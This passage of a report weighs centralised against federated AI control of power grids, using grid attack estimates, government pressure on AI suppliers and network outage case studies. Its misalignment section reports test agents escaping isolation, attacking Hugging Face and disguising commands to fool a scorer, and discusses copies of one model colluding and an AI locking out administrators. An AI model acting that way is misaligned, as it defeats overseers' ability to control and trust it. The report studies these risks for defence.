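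In an article for general readers, RAND drew on this paper and a related study to recommend human oversight and isolated test environments for grid AI. It also recommended that power companies report any use of AI in the electricity system. These precautions are sensible whether or not the simulation is right.

### A central authority or smaller moves

Tapia and colleagues offer two remedies. If the worse state is the game's true equilibrium, the gap between it and the best state is the price of anarchy, and a central authority might restore the best state by making several players change their actions together. Alternatively, industry practices or regulation could limit what each AI may do, which would keep control federated by leaving the players independent.

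The simulation tested limits on moves but no central authority, so it directly supports only the second remedy, which reduced welfare considerably. A central authority would not have to be a single AI operator. Reliability coordinators already have this kind of authority over separate operators in North America.

Limits on individual moves don't prevent many controllers from making a large change together. This can't happen in the game because only one player moves at a time. On a real grid, if forty controllers were each allowed to change output by 50 MW a minute and all responded to the same price, they could change total output by 2,000 MW in one minute. Operators would also need to limit the combined response.

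### Controllers that learn side by side

RAND's players follow a fixed rule, but many experimental grid controllers use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a score and gradually favour the actions that score well. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, is guaranteed to find the best strategy for a single learner under modest conditions. Hammond and colleagues explain that when several learners have partly conflicting interests, it can cycle through strategies without settling, because each learner's best action changes as the others learn. In some theoretical studies, chaotic behaviour became the norm as the number of learners grew. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such case among leading AI systems in 2025.

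*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system with one learning agent for each power line and another agent above them. Such a group rarely settles on good strategies on its own, so the designers first trained the agents to imitate an expert program. They also adjusted the rewards, because rewarding every agent for the whole grid's performance can make learning unstable, as an agent can't easily tell whether its own action earned the reward. All the line agents use the same neural network to process grid data, which exposes them to common-mode failure.

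Stability also depends on what each agent can observe. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026), ten generator agents learn to keep a grid stable after a fault. Each receives data from the generators with the strongest electrical connection to its own, because local readings alone would miss the disturbances most likely to reach it. But sharing data creates another weakness. According to *GridAnchor* (2026), earlier work on multi-agent control trains agents to act well but doesn't verify the messages they exchange during operation.

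Using different models doesn't alone solve the coordination problem. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models from three families compete for a limited resource, as electric cars might for charging stations. In each round, every agent decided whether to request a place without knowing the capacity or the number of competitors. When the resource had places for more than about half the agents, diverse agents that learned from experience almost never overloaded it. When it had fewer, they overloaded it more often than a simple baseline did. With a single place, the most sophisticated group overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, even though some of its members chose correctly 84 per cent of the time.

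Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical, cheap software. But the agents in his baseline had an advantage, because he set their probability of requesting a place to the capacity divided by the number of agents, while the other agents had to guess how often to try. For seven cars and two stations this probability is 2/7, and more than two cars would request a place in about 32 per cent of rounds. Identical agents that learned from experience did worst when places were scarce, so the experiment is better evidence for giving each agent the correct request probability than for giving them all the same software.

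## What concentrated control offers an attacker, its owner or a misaligned AI

Almost none of the failures described so far were deliberate. But a system that can balance a region's supply and demand can also black the region out, so control of it is valuable to anyone who wants to cause harm or make a credible threat. An outsider might break into the controller. Its owner might use it as leverage, or a government might force the owner to. The AI might also act against its instructions.

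### What a $100 billion attack would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates that a cyberattack on the US grid would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week to cost $100 billion. The 2003 blackout affected half as many people, most of whom got their power back much sooner. The disruption would be about 10,000 times greater than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

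The scenario amounts to 700 million person-days without power, at a cost of about $140 each. One ten-thousandth of that is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people without power for six hours. The best-known real attack, in Ukraine in December 2015, was roughly that size, cutting off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, reported that as of March the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

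The cost of such a blackout is less certain than the number of people who would lose power. In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC, lose power. According to Insurance Journal, Lloyd's estimated losses of up to $1 trillion, ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people.

GovAI considers two ways attackers could cause such a blackout. They could physically damage important equipment, or they could start a cascade and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI finds no single technical step that holds attackers back in either case. The main limit seems to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

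Recent evidence about AI is consistent with this. The security company Frenos tested ten models in simulations, and the best three produced workable attack plans in about 90 per cent of attempts. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. In a real case, intruders used commercial AI models against the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the AI sped up known methods, but that the intruders never reached the systems that run the water supply. Both accounts, which come from companies that sell security services, suggest that AI has made planning an attack much easier than carrying one out.

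### How a shared controller changes the constraint

GovAI's finding concerns today's grid, which has many separately run control systems. A single controller for a whole continent would weaken the constraint, because its owner would already have done much of the coordination by connecting the plants, putting every region's data into one format and giving one system the authority to send commands. An intruder who took over that system would gain all of this, and might need to breach only one well-guarded target instead of a hundred.

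Attackers would still face some constraints. Relays and governors would still respond to local conditions, and crews could still operate equipment by hand. To keep 100 million people without power for a week, attackers would have to obstruct repairs in a great many places. A shared controller would therefore help them start a blackout more than prolong it. How much it would help also depends on what it is allowed to do, including how much power it can switch at once and whether it can change relay settings.

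Shared software can give attackers similar reach without a central controller. In 2017, the computer worms WannaCry and NotPetya copied themselves from machine to machine. Their makers didn't have to attack each victim separately, because so many computers ran software with the same flaws. A separate GovAI report estimates that the worms caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively, and that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental kill switch.

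Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, argues that dispersing solar panels, batteries and control systems makes a power grid harder to attack because an adversary has to disrupt more targets. But it also notes that companies increasingly control many of these devices together, with help from AI. The security vendor Gridlock modelled an attack on British batteries and found that compromising around 400 of them, or 29 per cent of national capacity, could black out the country, as Batteries International reports. An attacker would face the coordination problem that GovAI describes if 400 companies controlled those batteries separately, but might have to breach only one company if that company controlled them all.

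### Who would attack

GovAI doubts that making such attacks easier would much change the risk from the most capable states. They may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside an active conflict. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of US Cyber Command, says that states know the United States would respond, and perhaps not only in cyberspace. But Washington Free Beacon's *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinionated article in a partisan outlet, points out that the threat of retaliation has not fully protected the United States against Iran.

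A state might therefore prefer a smaller attack. In one scenario in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), an attacker cuts off about a million customers, enough to cause billions of dollars in losses but not enough to make retaliation certain. GovAI finds that attacks causing $10 billion in losses are qualitatively easier than those causing $100 billion, and suggests that an AI model's ability to carry out the smaller kind may be a more useful warning sign.

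GovAI is also not very worried about less skilled attackers in the $100 billion scenario. It reasons that an AI able to guide them through such an attack would probably pose more serious risks elsewhere. This argument would be weaker for a grid with one shared controller, because if the controller did much of the coordinating, a less capable AI might be enough to guide them.

### Whether one operator would be better defended

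A large operator can afford better security than a small utility. The Internet Security Alliance's *ISA NATIONAL DEFENSE CYBER THREAT REPORT* reports that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon went undetected for more than 300 days in the network of a Massachusetts power utility in 2023. Small utilities may also face weaker rules. In 2019, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, criticised the threshold above which companies must follow the full set of grid security standards. The analysis behind the threshold had not considered a coordinated attack on many scattered systems that each fall below it.

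One operator could also look for suspicious activity in all regions at once. POWER's *Project Glasswing* cites research by the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that in 75 per cent of the company breaches it studied, the victims' logs showed signs of the intrusion, but these were scattered across separate tools and nobody acted in time. Amazon Web Services says AI has cut the time its engineers spend analysing logs from six hours to seven minutes. Both companies sell such tools, but it is plausible that searching combined logs with AI would catch intrusions sooner. A utility with two security staff couldn't monitor its systems as closely.

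An invented example shows how much better the defence would have to be. Suppose that ten regional controllers each have a 5 per cent chance of a breach in a given year, independently of one another, and that the harm equals the square of the number of regions lost. Losing two regions is then four times as bad as losing one. With n regions and a breach probability p, the expected harm is

E[N²] = n · p · (1 − p) + (n · p)² = 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725

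where N is the number of regions breached. If a single controller runs all ten regions and its chance of a breach is q, the expected harm is 10² · q, or 100q. The two arrangements are equally risky when q is 0.00725. The single controller therefore has to be about seven times as hard to breach as each regional one, with a breach every 138 years on average instead of every 20.

If losing ten regions is ten times as bad as losing one, the expected harm is 0.5 for the regional controllers and 10q for the single one. The single controller then only has to be as secure as each regional one for the expected harm to be equal. For large blackouts, it is more realistic to assume that harm grows with the square of the number of regions lost, since neighbours share reserves and help each other restart, but nobody has measured the exact relationship.

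The result also depends on how independent the breaches are. An attacker who has learned to breach one utility can try the same approach on the next, especially if both use the same software. The table uses the beta factor from the discussion of shared software, which here means the fraction of breaches with a cause common to all ten regions.

| Fraction of breaches with a common cause | Expected harm per year, ten controllers | How many times harder to breach the single controller must be |
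|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 1 |

If all ten regions have the same weaknesses, federation offers no protection in this example, and a central operator with even slightly better defenses would be safer. This is another reason for regional operators to use different tools from one another.

The example also assumes that all regions breached in the same year are lost at the same time. If operators always dealt with one breach before the next began, the regional controllers' expected harm would be only 0.5, and the single controller would have to be ten times as hard to breach. But intruders who can stay hidden for 300 days can wait until they have access to several utilities and then act in all at once.

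A continental controller seems able to achieve a sevenfold advantage over a small utility in defending against ordinary criminals. That advantage is much less certain against a state, because the controller would attract attackers who would never target a rural cooperative.

Regional operators can also get some of the benefits of a large defender without giving up control. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a central channel for infrastructure operators, the US government and leading AI companies to fix vulnerabilities together. S&P Global reports that the order also directed agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools. The association of public power utilities has a federally funded programme to help its members assess and improve their security. However, shared security tools create a smaller version of the same problem, because one fault can affect many operators at once.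 In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed customers' computers around the world.

### When the owner or a government uses control as leverage

Better security doesn't protect against a harmful order from someone authorised to give it. The damage then depends on how many regions the order reaches and whether anyone can refuse it.

A government can act quickly through one supplier, as the United States did in June 2026. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company said the order was so broad that it had to disable both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026). It announced this on June 12, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg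 Traurig. Willison (2026), a software developer, still had access at 9:01 pm Eastern that evening and lost it at 9:59 pm.

Anthropic complied but disputed the government's reasons. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards, and that other companies' models had the same capability. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic promised, in a notice that Willison reproduced, to begin restoring access the next day. By then, most customers had been without the models for more than two weeks.

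No grid is known to have depended on either model. But if all operators in the Eastern and Western Interconnections used one American model for dispatch, an order like this would end access for the Canadian and Mexican operators, and might end it for the American ones too. Each operator that lost access would need another way to schedule its plants that same evening.

Switching suppliers can take months, even for a rich customer. Before a dispute in early 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW (2026). The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that could expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage by adversaries (Reuters, *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026). By June, the Pentagon had completed only about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk (2026) reported.

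On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, according to Huamani (2026). But an appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while a parallel case continued, according to MeriTalk. Courts can correct an abuse of power over a supplier, but they took months in this case, and a grid operator under pressure may have only minutes to decide.

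The number of operators affects the chance that at least one refuses an unlawful order. Suppose a government unlawfully orders operators to cut off power, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. A single operator would comply 80 per cent of the time. With ten regional operators, eight would still comply on average, but there would be an 89 per cent chance that at least one refuses. An operator that refuses can keep its own region supplied and alert the courts and its neighbours.

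Operators with a right to refuse could also resist a legitimate emergency order, which is why reliability coordinators in North America can overrule them. Ten operators under one national government may all have to obey the same law, so federation protects better against this kind of pressure when the operators are in different countries.

Governments already treat access to other countries' grids as a weapon. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* describes strong evidence that China has infiltrated US energy systems, though without causing outages so far. It also mentions reports that US Cyber Command switched power off and on in Venezuela in January 2026 during the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Both states had to break in, but a government with legal authority over the company that runs a foreign grid's AI might only have to order the company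 to act.

The owner of the only controller could also use its position to raise its price or demand more data. Regional operators that had lost the ability to run their grids without the controller would have little choice but to agree. No AI supplier is known to have threatened a grid operator in this way. The Pentagon's slow transition suggests that a customer might need a long time to become independent of such a supplier.

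### An AI that acts against its instructions

A misaligned AI has goals that its developers and users didn't intend. The best evidence on how AI systems exceed their instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The agents weren't supposed to have contact with each other, but AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that 1,206 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also got out of the test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted from July 11 to 13. OpenAI didn't detect it until July 19.

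Some agents also falsified the record of what they were doing. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed about 1,300 long transcripts and found at least 96 in which an agent made it look as if it were running a different command. The investigators noted that the agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, not people.

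The incident shows that agents can exceed their task, that isolation can fail, and that a leading developer can take days to notice. It doesn't show that a grid controller would behave this way, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, while a dispatch model has a different task and different training. None of the agent incidents reported in 2026 shows an AI seizing control of a power grid.

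Experts disagree about how far such behaviour could go. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, as calling this "far-fetched".

If a concentrated controller went wrong, fewer people could take over from it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a scenario in which an AI treats human delays as a risk and locks administrators out, and people then lose trust in AI and take systems offline. On a grid, taking systems offline could cause an outage if staff had no other way to balance supply and demand. Under federated control with diverse tools, unaffected regions could still supply power and help restart the affected ones.

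The *Playbook* estimates the cost of its scenario by supposing that Hurricane Sandy or Maria had hit the whole United States. Maria caused an estimated $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, equal to 87 per cent of the island's yearly economic output. The comparison gives some idea of what a long loss of electricity, ports and hospitals could cost, although some of the hurricanes' damage came directly from wind and water. It does not show how likely an AI is to cause such a loss.

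People also need to know when the controller is misbehaving. In the Axios article, Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, warns of a world in which AI both carries out cyberattacks and detects them, then reports to human decision-makers. The same concern applies to a controller that both runs the grid and produces the displays its operators see. The staff of a continental controller would have no independent neighbour to give them the kind of warning that RWE gave E.ON in 2006.

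In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, the consultant Tom Alrich argues that an AI agent built on a language model should never control the main US grid. He writes that nobody can audit such a model beforehand and that the grid needs "100% certainty". No relay or human dispatcher offers that either, so his standard would rule out every existing form of control. His more convincing argument is that engineers can usually find and remove the cause of an ordinary software fault, but with a language model they can't be sure that the same problem won't come back in a slightly different form.

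Alrich accepts AI that only advises, and notes that current US security standards don't restrict it because it doesn't directly affect the grid within 15 minutes. But an AI that frames the operator's choices can come close to making the decision, as with eGridGPT.

### Why copies of one model may not protect each other

Giving each region its own controller may not limit what a misaligned AI can do if the controllers are copies of one model. Every copy inherits the tendencies the model acquired in training, so a dangerous tendency that testing missed would be present in every region.

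Testing the ten copies separately would reveal little more than testing one thoroughly. The tendency might also appear only in a situation the tests didn't include, such as a real emergency. A disturbance that spreads across a synchronous area would put all the copies in that situation at the same time.

Misalignment could be worse than an ordinary shared fault because copies of a misaligned model might help each other. A region normally relies on its neighbours to object to a dangerous plan, but a neighbour's copy might approve the plan for the same reason the region's own copy proposed it. Cutting the communication links between the controllers might not prevent this, because copies that face similar data could reach the same decision without exchanging a message. This concern is theoretical, and there is little direct evidence about how such copies would behave on a grid.

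The July incident suggests that agents coordinate imperfectly. MINT Research reports that the agents cooperated but also got into conflicts, duplicated each other's efforts and pursued different lines of work. About 500 of the 1,206 agents didn't join the attack. Regional copies with different data and instructions might not all act together either. But if ten regional controllers split in the same proportion, about six would join an attack, which could be more than enough to exhaust a synchronous area's reserves.

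An AI supervisor may also fail if it shares the weaknesses of the AI it supervises. After the July incident, AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped analyse the evidence. According to MINT Research, they repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and were too confident. Nothing suggests that they did so to protect the other agents, but an unreliable supervisor can miss misconduct without intending to. The human investigators reached major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. Regulators investigating a single continental AI operator might similarly depend on its cooperation.

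Regional control rooms would still be useful even if all of them used the same model. Each would have its own staff, who could switch the AI off, run the region with equipment that works without it, and warn neighbouring regions. A region that gave up either the staff or the equipment to save money would lose this protection.

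## Communication networks: central controllers and their outages

Some communication networks have a single controller for a whole continent, which no power grid has. For more than a decade, Google has used central software to direct traffic between its data centres around the world. Detailed accounts of large outages at Facebook, the Canadian carrier Rogers and Amazon Web Services (AWS) are useful evidence about how centralised systems fail, although data networks can tolerate mistakes that a grid can't.

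### Why data networks tolerate local decisions

The buffers that let routers delay traffic are small. If 12 gigabits arrive every second for a link that can carry 10, a router with room for one gigabit is full after half a second and starts to discard packets. The senders then slow down and resend the missing packets. Downloads take longer, but nobody has to coordinate the senders. A grid can't delay delivery in this way. If generation fell short by 20 per cent of the generators' rating, with the inertia of the earlier example (H = 4 seconds), frequency would drop from 50 to 49 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

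Unlike electric power, a packet takes the link that the router's table specifies, so a network can send traffic around a broken or crowded link. *B4*, a 2013 paper by Google engineers, reports that long-distance links typically run at an average of 30–40 per cent of capacity. The spare capacity hides almost every link or router failure from customers, but the network costs two to three times as much as a fully used one.

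This tolerance lets the Internet work as a federation of tens of thousands of separately run networks, which exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours decide by their own policies, without central approval, whether to send traffic that way.

The owner of a single network could set every route centrally, but traditionally each router calculates its own. Each router sends the others a list of its links, and they all calculate the shortest paths from the same map. This can waste capacity. Suppose two routes connect two cities, and each can carry 100 gigabits per second. Every router picks the shorter route, so if demand is 150, a third of the traffic doesn't fit while the longer route stays empty. A central controller with data on total demand would send 100 one way and 50 the other.

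### Google's central controller

Software-defined networking moves these decisions from the routers to programs on separate servers. The network equipment keeps a table that assigns packets to links, and the programs fill it in. Google used this approach for B4, the private network that connects its data centres. A central server collects demand from every site, divides the traffic over several paths and sends instructions to controllers at each site. Jain and colleagues report that many links ran at close to 100 per cent of capacity and that the average was 70 per cent.

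Google could fill its links because much of the traffic on B4 can wait. In a hypothetical example, two links each carry 100 gigabits per second, and 60 of the combined 200 are urgent. If one link fails, the other carries the 60 urgent gigabits and 40 of the rest, and the remaining 100 wait. Both links can therefore run full without putting urgent traffic at risk. In the grid example at the start of this report, the N-1 rule let the operator use only half the capacity of its two lines, because the city's demand couldn't wait.

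A large part of the gain in Google's B4 network comes from flexible demand, with or without a central controller. Jain and colleagues found that central routing raised throughput by an average of 14 per cent over shortest-path routing on a day's real traffic. They argue that the benefit is greater during failures and peaks. Google also controls the applications and servers at both ends of B4, which has only a few dozen sites. A grid operator can postpone demand from car chargers and some factories, but not from hospitals.

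Losing the central server did not interrupt traffic in Google's tests, because the switches kept following their last instructions. Staff can also turn off the central program with what Jain and colleagues call a "big red button", and traffic then falls back to shortest-path routing.

B4, the network that connects Google's data centers, had an outage after staff moving equipment at the company's largest site accidentally gave a new switch the same identity as an existing one. The two switches sent out conflicting descriptions of the network, and the flood of messages overloaded the connection between controllers and switches. Staff restarted the controllers, but a hidden bug kept them from recovering under heavy load. The system recovered only after staff diverted all traffic from the site, turned off central routing and restarted the controllers from scratch.

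### Dividing the controller into domains

Google later replaced B4's control software with Orion, which also runs the networks inside its data centres. In *Orion*, Ferguson, Gribble and colleagues (2021) compare using one controller for all of Google's networks with using a separate one for each switch. A single controller is simpler and easier to optimise, but one fault could affect everything. Google chose a middle course and divided its networks into domains, each with its own copy of the controller.

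In Google's data centres, many parallel paths connect groups of machines through a central layer of switches. Four routing controllers each manage a quarter of the paths between every pair of groups. If one controller fails, the data centre loses at most 25 per cent of its capacity, and all the groups stay connected. This design makes the software more complicated, and it makes routes less efficient when equipment failures affect the four parts unevenly. Google considered dividing control further, but found that the extra complexity would bring little improvement.

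Regional grid control instead divides the grid by territory, so a region could black out if its controller failed badly. A grid could copy Google's design by having four controllers each dispatch a quarter of the plants in every region. If one controller failed, the other three would still control three quarters of each region's plants. But the four controllers would have to coordinate closely, because power from all the plants flows over the same lines.

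Orion also has a rule for switches that stop responding, because the controller can't tell whether a switch has failed or only the connection to it. If a few switches stop responding, the controller routes traffic around them. If many do, it leaves the traffic as it is, which Google calls "fail static". If 16 switches share the traffic equally, avoiding one removes about 6 per cent of capacity, but avoiding 12 would remove 75 per cent, and a communication fault is more likely than 12 simultaneous breakdowns. Ferguson and colleagues report that this situation arises fairly often and that leaving the traffic alone is almost always right. They add that a central controller can judge this much better than separate routers, which have only local information, and this is an advantage of concentrated control.

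The rule works only if the software can distinguish missing data from an empty list. In 2018, a program on B4 stopped receiving route data and correctly used its stored copy. Maintenance staff then restarted the program, which erased the copy. Other programs could not detect that the data was missing, and their responses caused severe congestion for low-priority traffic.

According to Ferguson and colleagues, Google cut network downtime by a factor of 50 in its data centres and 100 on B4. These gains came from improving a system that was already centrally controlled, so they don't show that central control is more reliable than local control.

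### Facebook, October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. A command intended to check the backbone's capacity disconnected the entire backbone. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug stopped it from doing so.

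A second automatic system then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run servers for the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. If a site can't reach the data centres, it withdraws its BGP routes so that users go to a healthy site. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but the whole backbone was down, so every site withdrew its routes and the working DNS servers became unreachable. A controller with a view of all the sites might have detected the common cause and left the routes in place, as Orion does.

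The failure affected Facebook's users worldwide, but other companies' networks kept running. According to Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, it looked from outside as if someone had "pulled the cables" from Facebook's data centres.

Engineers couldn't repair the backbone remotely because both their normal connection and their separate emergency network were down. The loss of DNS also disabled many of their diagnostic tools. They had to go to the data centres, where strict security delayed them and made the equipment hard to modify. They then restored services gradually to avoid a surge in traffic and power use. Staff had practised restarting a data centre or a whole region, but had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

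### Rogers, July 2022

The Rogers outage left more than 12 million Canadian customers without service for up to 26 hours and disrupted electronic payments and emergency calls. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecom regulator, found that staff had deleted a filter from some routers during an upgrade. Without the filter, these routers sent a flood of Internet routes to the routers at the core of the network. The core routers had no limit on how many routes they would accept and crashed within minutes.

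An algorithm had first rated the upgrade "High" risk, but lowered the rating to "Low" after the earlier phases went well. Staff therefore didn't have to test the sixth phase in a laboratory or get approval from senior managers. But the five earlier phases had made different changes, so their success was little evidence of how dangerous it was to delete this filter. An AI system that rates the risk of switching operations on a grid could make the same mistake if it relied too heavily on past success.

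The Rogers outage shows the danger of a shared core. Mobile and home Internet traffic used the same core routers, so customers lost both at once. Rogers later decided to give mobile traffic a separate core. The outage isn't evidence against central controllers in particular, because the fault spread through ordinary routing, in which routers pass routes to one another.

Repairs were slow because the network that staff used to manage the routers also depended on the failed core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another carrier, and many employees had only Rogers phones, so the company had to send them SIM cards from competitors. Staff had also made several changes that night and couldn't at first read the error logs of the crashed routers, so they took about 14 hours to find the cause.

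Separate operators helped in this case. Some Rogers customers reached emergency services through the rival networks Bell and Telus. But many phones didn't switch networks, because Rogers' radio masts were still working even though its core network was down.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS outage began when two copies of the same program interfered with each other. Many AWS services depend on DynamoDB, a database that customers reach through a DNS record. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly makes a plan for this record, and three copies of another program put the plan into effect. The copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that the others can continue if one fails. Late on October 19, 2025, Pacific time, the following happened:

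1. One copy fell far behind while applying a plan.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked earlier that its plan was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true.
4. The second copy deleted the old plan, which was now in use. The DNS record was left empty.

Having three copies didn't help, because they all changed the same record. None could repair it afterwards, so engineers had to correct it by hand.

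The fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services well beyond Amazon. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Some customers in other regions also had problems because a data-analysis service checked their identities in Northern Virginia. AWS later switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the flaw.

Engineers identified the DNS problem within 50 minutes and restored the record in under three hours, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. They first had to repair some of their own tools. The system that starts new virtual servers then became overloaded as it tried to re-register a huge number of machines. Each attempt expired before it finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system. Later, health checks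 automatically removed working equipment from service until engineers turned off the automatic removal. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy throughout, much as B4's switches keep working without their controller.

### Outages in 2026

In July 2026, a software defect disrupted mobile phones, payment terminals and transport across Australia. Telecompaper's *Telstra blames software defect for nationwide mobile outage* reports that the carrier Telstra found the problem at about 4:30 am and had resolved it by 4 pm. The defect affected several nodes that synchronise time across the network. Mobile networks need accurate common timing, partly so that neighbouring masts don't interfere with each other. Although these networks can buffer data, they share a clock much as a synchronous area of a power grid shares a frequency. The outage brought Telstra under close regulatory scrutiny, according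 to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026).

Verizon, the largest US mobile network, also blamed software for an outage that lasted much of January 14. In NPR's *Verizon just had a big outage. Here's what we know* (2026), the network researcher Sanjoy Paul says the move from hardware to software has made networks more flexible but less reliable.

*Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) reports that systems at Microsoft, Apple and the US Federal Aviation Administration failed within days of one another in November. Their timing alone doesn't show a common cause. After that month's air travel disruptions, the US transportation secretary told Congress that his department needed to watch its contractors more closely (Scripps News, *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control*, 2026).

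Attacks seem to cause a minority of outages. In *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, Millward (2026) cites a report by the software company Splunk that attributes about 30 per cent of downtime events to cybersecurity problems and 43 per cent to network and IT problems.

### When the grid and the network need each other

Energy companies and utilities were among the Rogers customers that lost service. No blackout is known to have followed, and large grid operators usually have private links for their most important signals. But a blackout can disable public networks as their batteries run down. Mobile masts often have only a few hours of battery power, and Spain took more than 15 hours to restore its transmission grid after its 2025 blackout.

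Data centres are also large electricity customers. During Facebook's 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts. A fault in a large group of AI data centres could have a much greater effect. If it cut their demand by 1,000 MW on a grid with a frequency response of 5,000 MW/Hz, frequency would rise by 0.2 Hz. If the grid's AI dispatch program ran in the same data centres, the fault could also disable the program meant to reschedule the power plants.

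Google's engineers avoid a similar problem by not letting Orion depend on higher-level services that need the network, because those services might be unavailable when Orion has to repair the network. An AI grid controller in a distant data centre has this problem if it depends on public networks that lose power in a blackout. Backup generators at the data centre wouldn't be enough, since every link between it and the control room would need backup power too.

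Dispatch is slow enough that distance matters little, and the number of components that must all work matters more. Suppose an AI dispatcher needs a local connection, a long-distance carrier, a cloud region and the model, and each is available 99.9 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all four are available at once 99.6 per cent of the time, which leaves about 35 hours a year without AI dispatch.

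Those hours could come in one or two long outages. Google's switches can use old routes for a while, but power plants can't follow an old schedule for long. If demand rises by 50 MW a minute on a winter morning, a frozen schedule is 3,000 MW short after an hour. Local controllers could cover the gap from reserves at first, but Rogers needed 14 hours just to find its fault. A grid operator that relied on remote AI would need a way to make a new schedule without it well within the first hour.

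### What partitioning leaves in place

A single owner can divide control of its networks so that one failed controller does limited damage, as Google does. Two of Google's outages show how this protection can fail. In one, a faulty configuration made one of the four routing controllers in a data centre delete all its forwarding rules. Google was updating the controllers one at a time, but its rollout program checked only whether important traffic was getting through. The other controllers had enough capacity for that traffic, so the program continued until all four had the faulty configuration and all the important traffic was lost. Google now confirms that each update has worked before starting the next.

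The other outage, in 2019, was due to shared hosting. Google had divided its network controllers into domains, but the computing clusters they ran on didn't follow the same boundaries. Maintenance at one facility triggered a series of errors that shut down controllers in several clusters. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the failure was significantly larger than Google had designed its networks to withstand.

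Partitioning also leaves the same software in every domain, which exposes them all to common-mode failure. It does not protect against the owner, or against an intruder with the owner's powers, because either can send an order to every domain. Rogers could borrow SIM cards from its competitors because Canada has several mobile networks. Most places have only one set of power lines, so customers have no other network if the owner's whole system fails or the owner cuts them off.

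## What a federated system with diverse tools requires

In a federation, unlike in Google's partitioned networks, nobody can send the same order to every part, so the operators need agreed rules and some extra equipment to coordinate. For example, four regional operators might share one 50 Hz synchronous area. Each uses an AI model to draft its dispatch schedules, and together they keep reserves for a sudden loss of 1,500 MW.

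| Region | Demand | Generation | Exchange | AI model | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12,000 MW | 14,000 MW | Exports 2,000 MW | Supplier 1 | Own computers |
| East | 10,000 MW | 10,000 MW | None | Built in-house | Own computers |
| South | 8,000 MW | 6,500 MW | Imports 1,500 MW | Supplier 2 | Cloud company 1 |
| West | 4,000 MW | 3,500 MW | Imports 500 MW | Supplier 3 | Cloud company 2 |

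### What the regions share

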